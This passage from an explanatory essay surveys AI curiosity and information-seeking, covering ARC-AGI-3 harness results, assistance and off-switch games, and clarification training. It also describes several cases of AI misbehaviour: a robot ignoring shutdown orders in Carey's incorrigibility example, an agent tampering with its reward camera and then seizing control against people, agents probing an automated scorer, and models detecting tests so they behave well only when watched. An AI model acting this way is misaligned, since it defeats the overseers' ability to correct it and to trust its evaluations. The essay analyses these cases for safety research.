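These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses older material when the record gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard harness. It scored 96.7% with the adapter, even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

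OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's benchmark score of 7.8% came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness, still a large improvement, rather than the 99.9% used in many reports of Astra's success. Scores in the standard harness have continued to rise, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%.

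The harness matters so much because some of the strongest models also need memory, as Rentschler and Roberts found a small transformer did. If an agent presses a switch, finds that it opens a gate, and then loses the reasoning that connected the two, it has to press the switch again.

ARC Prize also measured how efficiently Astra explored. It had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The best models mostly play efficiently once they have learned how a game works, though ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people, even in games they could win.

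Astra's notes and programs partly show how it did this. It recorded objects, positions and rules in its own shorthand. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the patrols and a third to check its predictions against what it observed.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had already found nearly 90% of the listed facts in Ye and colleagues' worlds, so the bandit results don't hold for language-model agents in general. Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test of fixed puzzles, and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the difference may come from the harness, but a model that is good at solving puzzles it is given in full can evidently still be bad at finding out what the puzzle is.

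ARC-AGI-3 reveals little about why an agent seeks information. The player can't finish a level without learning how the game works, so even an agent that cares only about finishing has good reason to investigate. The games are also small and predictable, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize cautions that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. An agent in an office would have no level to complete and could look up thousands of facts, most of them useless.

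### Whether to call it curiosity

Researchers disagree about whether any of this deserves the word "curiosity". Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore at random and not out of curiosity. One of the paper's co-authors is Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding learning progress. They draw five requirements from that tradition:

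1. The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

A system that meets the first four is curious about a subject someone has given it. The fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity, where nobody supplies the subject. Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent studying a new material curious if it held several rival hypotheses, worked out which experiment would best decide between them, ran that one and used the result to choose the next. They would not call it curious if it only thought of many varied experiments, ran them in any order and added the results to its notes.

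They find that many methods with "curiosity" in their name fail the first requirement. The bonus in *CDE* rewards a model for answers it considered unlikely, so it measures how unusual the model's own words are and doesn't involve the environment. Other systems meet some requirements but not the third. Voyager, for example, retains what it learns by building a library of working programs, but it doesn't choose actions for what they would reveal. They think WorldLLM meets the first four. It keeps a set of written hypotheses about its environment, revises them, and seeks out situations where they predict badly.

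The opposing view is that learning within the context window already qualifies. An agent's predictions about its environment improve as it reads the results of its actions, even though its weights stay the same. Some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model starts with many possible situations from its training and narrows them down as evidence arrives. For example, an agent that has found cutlery in three drawers will predict cutlery in the fourth.

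Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first two requirements. They argue that it doesn't satisfy the third, because task reward still drives the agent's actions, or the fourth, because the improvement lasts only as long as the text. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Engländer and colleagues in which agents discovered useful information in their environment and then failed to act on it.

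They argue partly from the fact that a language model in use is a fixed function. The same context always gives the same probabilities for the next word, so in their view only the input changes and the model itself learns nothing. This argument is weaker than it seems, because AIXI is also a fixed policy, and so is the knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter. That agent's only goal is to learn, and it would be odd to deny that it is curious just because its formula never changes.

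The fourth requirement is also doubtful as a test of motive. A person who can't form new memories might still open a strange box to find out what's inside, even though they would later forget the answer. Forgetting makes curiosity less useful, but it doesn't change why the person opened the box. In any case, some agents now keep what they learn outside the context window. Astra's program for checking its predictions against observations, saved in a file it could run again, looks much like what the first, second and fourth requirements describe.

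The third requirement comes closest to describing a motive to learn. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing it by giving the agent a choice between actions that are about equally useful for its task and seeing whether it prefers the more informative one. They would then switch off whatever part of the system rewards learning and see whether the preference disappears.

The result would depend on whether "equally useful" includes usefulness for later tasks. Suppose an agent has to carry a parcel to an exit through one of two equally long corridors, one with bare walls and the other with windows onto storerooms. If the agent will have more parcels to deliver tomorrow, knowing what is in the storerooms may help, so an agent that wants only to deliver parcels has a reason to take the corridor with windows. If this is its last parcel, it no longer has that reason. An agent that still prefers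 the windows either values learning for its own sake or has a habit of going where there is something to see.

The second half of the test is meant to find the source of the preference. It works for systems such as WorldLLM because designers can remove the reward for poor predictions. An ordinary language model has no separate part that rewards learning, so designers have nothing obvious to switch off. A developer could delete the words "intellectually curious" from its prompt, but this would only show whether the model had been following an instruction. For models of this kind, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has yet demonstrated curiosity in them, which is weaker than their main claim suggests.

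## Systems unsure what they are asked or rewarded for

An agent can explore a folder thoroughly and still not know what it is supposed to achieve. A nurse who asks for a rota may care most about fair weekends, low overtime or keeping two colleagues on different shifts, and her spreadsheet doesn't show which. To avoid working towards the wrong goal, the agent has to ask her or infer her priority from what she does.

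### A reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game for two players, a person and a robot. Researchers now call it an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what they want, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possibility. Stuart Russell, a co-author, has argued for building AI systems this way in general.

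The robot's final goal is always to get the person as much as possible of what she wants. It is unsure only about what she wants. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes her coffee but doesn't come to want any itself. Since they share the reward, the robot gains from learning what she wants and she gains from teaching it, so no designer has to add a separate reward for either.

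In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples, but not that the preference is slight, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. She does better to make one of each. That pair is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers from it that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. A robot that learns by watching should therefore expect people to demonstrate what they want, even when that makes them slightly less efficient.

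### What asking adds

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering a single action and doesn't know whether the person would like the result. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

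Suppose the action is worth +2 to her with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. If the robot asks first and she always decides correctly, it gets the 2 when the action is good and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 1.2. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
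|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 0.03 |

This gain is the value of information, with the person's decision as the observation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if she decides correctly, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working, but only because her decision is connected to the value of the action. If a random event such as a lightning strike triggered the switch instead, waiting would never be better than choosing the better of acting and stopping.

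People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a robot that is 60% sure the action is good should still leave the decision to her, because that is worth 0.96. A robot that is 99% sure would get about 1.78 by leaving it to her and 1.95 by acting. Even if she said no, it would put the chance that the action is good at about 92%, so it would go ahead.

Sometimes an AI system shouldn't let a person turn it off. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a self-driving car shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch if the only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

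### Growing sure, or wrongly sure

If each question uses up 0.05 units of the person's time, the robot in the table stops asking once it is more than about 98.3% sure. She would want this when the robot's confidence is justified, since a robot that checks everything is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Designers can give it more reason to defer by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

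A robot can ignore human correction when it is sure of its values but mistaken about them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one game in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the robot values the bad outcome at +54. It then expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. When she orders it to shut down, which is worth 0, the robot attributes the order to human error and carries on.

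The disaster happens in 5% of games and subtracts 50 each time, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game yields more than 2, the person loses on average whatever she does. The earlier theorems don't rule this out because they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about what she wants. A robot with the wrong sign in its formula can't do that, however many questions it asks, because it interprets every answer through the same formula.

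Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that relies on one small piece of verified code rather than on the robot's whole system of beliefs. Forcing the robot in this game to obey shutdown orders raises the person's average result to 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation where she can give the order, a faulty robot will do so, and the average becomes negative again.

To avoid false certainty, Russell proposed in a 2019 book that a machine give at least a small probability to every logically possible human preference. Even a small doubt can make asking worthwhile when the stakes are high. The robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.03 by asking about a possible harm of 3, but it gains 1.98 by asking about a possible harm of 300. As it grew more certain, it would stop asking about trivial matters well before it stopped asking about dangerous ones.

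Carey had already objected that reasoning over all possible values is intractable. Programmers would have to use approximations, and a mistake in one could remove the uncertainty meant to protect people. Russell's remedy is sound for an ideal reasoner, but a real machine would be uncertain only about what its designers had managed to let it be uncertain about.

Some false confidence comes simply from how a robot interprets people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. Once two blocks are stacked, the first shape needs one more on top and one at the side, in either order. The second shape needs a block at the side next.

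Suppose the person wants the second shape and places a block at the side. The robot assumes she picks at random among the efficient moves, so it expects this move half the time from someone building the first shape and every time from someone building the second. The move doubles the odds of the second shape. But if the robot started out 70% sure of the first shape, it is still 54% sure of it and builds the wrong one. A block on top would have made it even surer of the first shape, so nothing the person does can correct a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of that shape.

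Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat each of the person's moves as a deliberate signal. A block on top fits only the first shape, so someone who wanted that shape would have put one there. The robot therefore infers that a block at the side means the second shape. They prove that in a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning is enough to identify what the person wants. The method requires people to signal in the way the robot expects, and other researchers have worried that such robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about their users. It also doesn't solve Carey's sign error, because the right shape has to be on the robot's list from the start.

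### Why grading single replies discourages questions

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), rating one reply at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant.

Suppose a request has two possible meanings and the model can guess the right one 60% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, guessing scores 0.6 on average. A clarifying question scores 0 because it doesn't answer the request, even though it would lead to a right answer one turn later. Training that scores each reply separately therefore teaches the model to guess. If training scored the whole conversation, the question would earn close to 1. The model is like a bandit agent with only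 one pull, which has no reason to try a lever just to learn about it.

In an assistance game, the reward covers the whole interaction. Until recently, researchers had solved such games only with around ten or twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house. The assistant doesn't have the plans, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost it reward. The researchers then trained a network to predict both the house and the player's next moves, and had the assistant use those predictions to plan.

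With a simulated player, this assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real players rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7, and an expert human helper 4.0. When a player broke a block in a wall that the first assistant had built too high, it removed the other extra blocks. It had learned to use information about what the player wanted. The results don't show whether it ever acted to get such information, and it couldn't ask questions.

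Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same idea to conversation. They gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, credit for what its replies led to:

1. The model writes a possible reply to the user.
2. A second language model, which plays a user with a hidden goal, continues the conversation with it for a few turns.
3. The training code scores the whole conversation. The score goes up with success at the task and with another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and goes down with length.
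4. Training makes replies with higher average scores more likely.

One simulated user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The original model guessed at the details, converting everything to lower case and removing common words, and its program was wrong. The trained model asked which splitting method to use and how to handle errors, and its program passed every test. When Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies, the guess did better on immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because one was wrong and the other put off answering. Only the scores that took the next few turns into account strongly favoured asking.

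The gains across three kinds of task were moderate, and larger than those from a prompt that told the original model to ask questions:

| | Similarity to target document | Programs that passed | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original model, told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained model | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues also took a version of the model trained only on programming and tested it on questions about a passage of text. It asked for clarification on 52.84% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.26% for the original model, and on about 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. So training made the model more likely to ask, and somewhat better at telling when it needed to.

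In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and saved 10.4% of their time. The model that had only been told to ask took longer than either of the others, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

These results don't show that task success alone would have taught the model to ask, because the score also included a rating for engagement, and a judge may well find questions engaging. Looking ahead did help, since the same mixture of scores worked less well when Wu and colleagues applied it only to the immediate reply.

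### Rewarding the question itself

A later experiment separates these influences more clearly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial tables. The model could ask a simulated user up to three questions before answering. In one example, it had to answer "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", but the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", learned nothing and gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right one.

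All versions of the model received a reward for the final answer. Li and colleagues added two other rewards. The first is for asking a useful question. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward depends on the information gain, which is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the information gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. The second reward uses labels that mark which questions are ambiguous. It adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous question, and subtracts 0.3 if the model doesn't ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one.

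| Rewards | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and ambiguity labels | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

In the first row, the model was free to ask and got full credit for a right answer at the end, yet it rarely asked. Credit for later turns is necessary for learning to ask, but it wasn't enough here. The model had never asked before reinforcement learning, so it probably asked too few questions during training for the reward to reinforce asking. Norman and Clune's bandit agents had a similar problem when they stopped trying uncertain levers before they had learned to use the results.

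The model that asked for clarification most often also asked too much. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test questions had the same mix, around six in ten of its requests were unnecessary. When the model being trained judged the value of its own requests, instead of the frozen copy doing so, it asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous questions, and its answers got worse.

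*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that leave out many details, some of which matter more than others. Someone who wants a picture of a family at breakfast may care about the food, or about the table if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. Qwen3-8B could question a simulated user before it wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

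Training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the model asked one question for each missing detail. When it wasn't allowed to ask questions, the share was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the model had learned to ask better questions rather than guess better.

The trained models were less good at deciding how much to ask. When they could choose when to stop, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This isn't surprising, because they got no practice at stopping in training, where they had to keep asking until they had used up a fixed number of questions or the user lost patience. Because the models had to ask, the experiment is better evidence that a model can learn what to ask than that it will ask without being told to.

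M R and colleagues also had 76 people describe photographs to the original model or the trained one and stop whenever they liked. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, finished sooner and got pictures closer to the photographs. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, so people answered fewer partly because each one asked for more. People may also have stopped once they felt they had said the important things, which the simulated users were not designed to do.

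Imitating good questions seems to teach a model only part of how to ask them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a coding model that trained first on 3,000 examples of questions about incomplete bug reports. It often asked about details already in the report, or asked stock questions that would suit any bug. The researchers used reinforcement learning to correct both habits.

### Experiments on the reward signal

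A system can also be unsure what its reward measures. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world, but the agent's experience so far fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward depends on the number the box displays and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera reads.

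The agent could find out by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it normally gets a reward of 0.5 per step, has 100 steps left and gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance. If that hypothesis is right, the card brings it 1 per step from then on. If not, suppose the agent gets nothing for one step and then goes back to work. The expected reward from trying the card is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 49.5 = 54.55, compared with 50 for carrying on. The agent should try it even if it gives the camera hypothesis only a 1% chance, though with one step left it would need to be more than 50% sure.

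Ring and Orseau's delusion box also let an agent control its own reward. Here the agent starts out ignorant of what its reward depends on, and the value of information leads it to the discovery. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rely on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its surroundings, so the camera hypothesis will occur to it.
2. It understands what it could gain and lose by learning, and acts accordingly.
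3. It doesn't start out with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. The experiment has a low cost under both hypotheses.
5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible at all.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment, and assumptions 5 and 6 lead to the paper's larger conclusion that the agent would take control of the signal and then use ever more resources to protect it, against people if necessary. A designer could try to make any of the six assumptions false, for instance by building an agent that plans only a step or two ahead.

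A robot in an assistance game would have no use for the card, because its reward is what the person really wants and her answer is only evidence about that. A robot that forged a yes would learn nothing about whether the action was good. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. In practice, though, something has to calculate the reward during training. For language models, they suggest having another language model judge whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant could then be unsure whether its reward depended on completing the task or on the judge's verdict.

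All six assumptions presuppose that the agent is trying to get reward. Alexander Turner disputes that premise in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which is about reinforcement learning in general and isn't a reply to this paper. He argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, and that this doesn't make reward the trained system's aim. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded in training each time it picks up litter may develop a strong tendency to go after litter but no interest in the reward itself.

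If Turner is right, the robot has little reason to investigate its reward signal. Training can't strengthen a habit of covering the camera until the robot has covered it once. A robot that cares about litter and understands its own training might avoid covering the camera, as a person might refuse an addictive drug because of what it would make them want.

His argument fits methods that adjust a policy after it has acted, as developers do with language models. It doesn't fit AIXI, whose definition makes reward the goal, and it fits less well for systems that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. It also doesn't rule out a trained system coming to value reward. If a system trains on thousands of different tasks and can work out how each is graded, aiming for a high grade may be the one strategy that works on all of them.

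Evidence from real systems is scarce, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that OpenAI's agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed to want mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Knowing how the scorer works is equally useful to a system that values a high score for its own sake and to one that only wants to finish its task and treats a passing score as the sign that it has. The finding shows that agents can seek information about how they are judged, but it doesn't settle whether Turner is right about their aims.

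### Noticing a test and looking for one

A system that is unsure how people will judge its work may also be unsure whether it is being tested. For example, a language model asked to pay an invoice for exactly $10,000 from a company called Example Ltd may write that this looks like a test. It has inferred this from the text it was given, without taking any action to gather information. A model that has read many descriptions of AI tests can make this inference easily.

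If the model looks up Example Ltd in a company register to find out whether the situation is real, it is seeking information. But the lookup alone may not reveal that motive, because a careful clerk would also check the company before paying. A better experiment would offer the model a step that could reveal whether it was being tested but would not help with the task, and count how often the model took it.

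A system has a practical reason to find out whether it is in a test or in real use only if it might act differently as a result. A system that tries to find out without such a reason may be following a habit or valuing the knowledge for itself. One that does plan to act differently may intend to behave well only when someone is checking, but it may also have an innocent reason. For example, a conscientious agent would want to know whether a thousand files belonged to anybody before deleting them.

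## Two opposite proposals: an AI that values curiosity and an AI that understands without goals

Most of the systems discussed so far seek information to achieve some other goal, so whether people should welcome the search depends on that goal. Two opposite proposals are meant to avoid this problem. Elon Musk has suggested making curiosity an advanced AI's main goal, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that understands the world but has no goals.

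### Keeping people because they are interesting

In 2023, when his AI company xAI was new, Musk said he wanted to build an AI that was "maximally curious" and tried to understand the universe. He thought it would then favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

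He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI taught to be good could easily flip into its opposite, which is called the Waluigi effect after a video-game character who is the reverse of the hero Luigi. Alexander finds little evidence for this effect, and points out that a curious AI could also flip, into one that prefers dull moon rocks to cities.

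Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding agents for learning progress, holds a similar view. He expects advanced AIs to be fascinated by life and the civilisation that produced them, at least until they fully understand it.

Suppose an AI always does whatever will let it learn the most that year. It would learn 100 units from watching humanity in the first year, with the amount halving each year after that, and 30 units a year from a giant particle accelerator built from the Earth. The AI would watch people for two years, then start on the accelerator in the third, when watching would yield only 25 units.

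Musk could reply that people keep doing new things, so the amount left to learn would not fall so quickly. A curious AI would also have some reason to preserve what it did not yet understand, just as the knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter avoids traps that would cut it off from new observations. But these points only give the AI a reason to keep people as a source of data, not to treat them well. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm. The AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

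An AI that values curiosity might not need living people for long. Nate Soares thinks that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a drive for curiosity. Alexander suggests the AI could instead dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then simulate the rest using little compute.

Alexander would be happy for one of an AI's goals to be understanding the universe, but he objects to relying on that goal alone to keep people safe. Musk could add a second goal of protecting people, but someone would then have to decide what counts as protecting them, which is the kind of decision Musk hoped to avoid.

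### Which curiosity training would produce

Alexander also doubts that developers could give an AI the curiosity they had in mind. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. He imagines an AI that finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It passes every test of curiosity, but its goal could still be any of these:

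- It wants to know where every atom in the solar system is, with more weight on the ones people find interesting. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one leaves nothing to be unsure about.
- It is curious only about things that already exist. It might stop people from having children, who would make the world more complicated.
- It measures interest by complexity. It might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than they are.

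The third case is the noisy-television problem on a much larger scale. Rewarding learning progress instead of complexity would deal with this case but not the other two. The game experiments are another reason for doubt, because agents trained on a novelty reward may have learned only habits that took them to new places.

Alexander acknowledges that developers would have similar trouble installing any goal, but he expects curiosity to be harder than obedience. Companies can use an obedient AI for office work now and find its faults before it becomes powerful, whereas a maximally curious AI has no obvious use in an office. They could also ask an obedient AI to help make its successors safe, while a curious one might prefer to study something else, such as insects.

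An obedient AI's curiosity is also easier to reverse. If Musk had an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be maximally curious and then order it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI whose only final goal was curiosity would have no reason to stop when ordered to, unless it would learn more by obeying than by continuing.

### Whether a capable AI would become curious anyway

Some people think developers won't need to build curiosity into a superintelligent AI, because it is bound to be curious anyway. Soares answered that an AI can investigate by calculation, without a drive to learn. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky extend this argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

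Some discoveries are too unexpected to predict by calculation. Someone who digs up an odd patch of earth out of curiosity may find buried treasure, even though no sensible estimate would have justified digging. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection by arguing that human curiosity is already selective. People are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about their hand still being attached to their wrist in the morning. Evolution tuned these reactions to what had tended to be worth investigating. An AI could study what has been worth investigating in the past and adopt a policy, such as always checking on squawks but digging up odd patches only when digging takes little effort. It could then improve the policy much faster than evolution can.

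They also doubt that human curiosity is especially effective at leading people to useful explanations. For a long time, people were satisfied that lightning came from an angry Thor. Students today are often bored by the mathematics of how lightning works, although it is far more useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Suppose someone offers to make it enjoy discovery for its own sake. The AI predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but that it would use some resources for discovery that could have gone into cubes. It judges the offer by its present goal, so it refuses. They compare the offer to a pill that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People open car doors so they can drive somewhere, for example to buy groceries, and the pill would not make them any better at that.

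The AI would make fewer cubes on average if it accepted the change. For example, suppose an investigation uses resources that could have made 10 cubes, and the AI expects the result to help it make 7 more. It should not investigate. If the change made each discovery as attractive as 5 cubes, the investigation would seem worth 12, so the AI would go ahead and lose 3 cubes on average. If the result would help it make 15 cubes, it would investigate with or without the change. So if its estimates are right, enjoying discovery changes its behaviour only in cases where it ends up with fewer cubes on average.

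A real system's estimates could easily be wrong. If it regularly undervalued discoveries by 5 cubes, an enjoyment of discovery worth 5 cubes to it would correct the error, and it would make more cubes. Adding 5 cubes to its estimates would have the same benefit. If the AI later learned to estimate accurately, it could drop that adjustment, whereas an AI that enjoyed discovery would keep investigating things that were not worth the effort.

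Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about boredom. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake but can't work out the recipe in advance. It might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind, then keep making the best one until the end of time. People would find this intolerably dull, but the AI would have explored as much as its goal required.

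### A drive that comes before the calculation

The titanium-cube maker can already calculate the value of information when someone makes it the offer, but a system early in training can't. A built-in drive to explore might therefore still help that system become capable.

The strongest reason to expect curious AIs is that developers may train them to be curious on purpose. Developers already add novelty rewards, as they did for the game Montezuma's Revenge, and a developer with a similar problem might well do the same. The AI would then be curious before it could evaluate arguments, so nobody would have to persuade it to value curiosity.

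A curiosity drive may not be necessary, though. Language models acquire most of their knowledge from text that other people collected, and some agents have learned to explore from task reward alone. Developers who use a novelty reward can remove it from later training once the system has learned to seek information for other reasons. People often seek information without being curious, as when they read a tedious tax guide because they want the refund.

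*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* concedes that language models may get "some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values just like humans did", where terminal values are final goals. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, which they expect to differ from human curiosity. They also think that an AI with a curiosity drive might later replace it with a more efficient calculation.

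That last prediction is hard to reconcile with the titanium cubes example. An AI that already valued discovery for its own sake would judge the replacement by that value and expect to make fewer of the discoveries it cared about, so it should refuse, for the same reason that the cube maker refuses to become curious. The prediction is more plausible for an AI that has an urge to explore but doesn't value the urge, like a person who would gladly lose the habit of checking their phone. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a drive from whatever makes a mind approve of it. Their argument is therefore good evidence that intelligence won't create a love of discovery, but weaker evidence that a love of discovery created in training would disappear.

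This does little to support Musk's proposal, because an AI that became curious by accident would be curious about whatever its training happened to favour. Even mild curiosity could conflict with its work. For example, an AI treating a patient might be curious about what would happen without the treatment.

### An AI meant to explain and predict

Bengio's proposal starts from the opposite worry, that AI systems already acquire too many goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called Scientist AI, which would produce theories about the world and use them to give the probability that a statement is true. LawZero, a nonprofit developing the idea, bases it on the principle that understanding the world can be separated from having any preference about what happens in it.

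Bengio and colleagues think an agent needs three things to be dangerous: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. They want to keep the intelligence, limit the system's actions to giving probabilities, and remove the goals. By their definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, for example, while a program trained only to give accurate probabilities that a photograph shows a cat has no such preference. It would acquire one if its designers penalized mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

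The system would also have no memory of earlier questions, so the same question would always get the same answer. This is meant to prevent it from storing a plan between questions.

### How it is to be trained

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the training in more detail. They call the part that gives probabilities the Predictor:

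1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. A measurement, a proof or the output of a program counts as a fact. Most other text becomes a record that a particular source said something, such as that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards.
2. The Predictor learns to weigh possible explanations of these records. It favours explanations that are short and fit the data. When someone has claimed something, one of the possible causes it must consider is that the claim is true.
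3. Training scores the Predictor only by how close it comes to the ideal probabilities given a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens because of its answers can affect its score.
4. After training, separate software decides which answers to release. It uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm to block dangerous ones.

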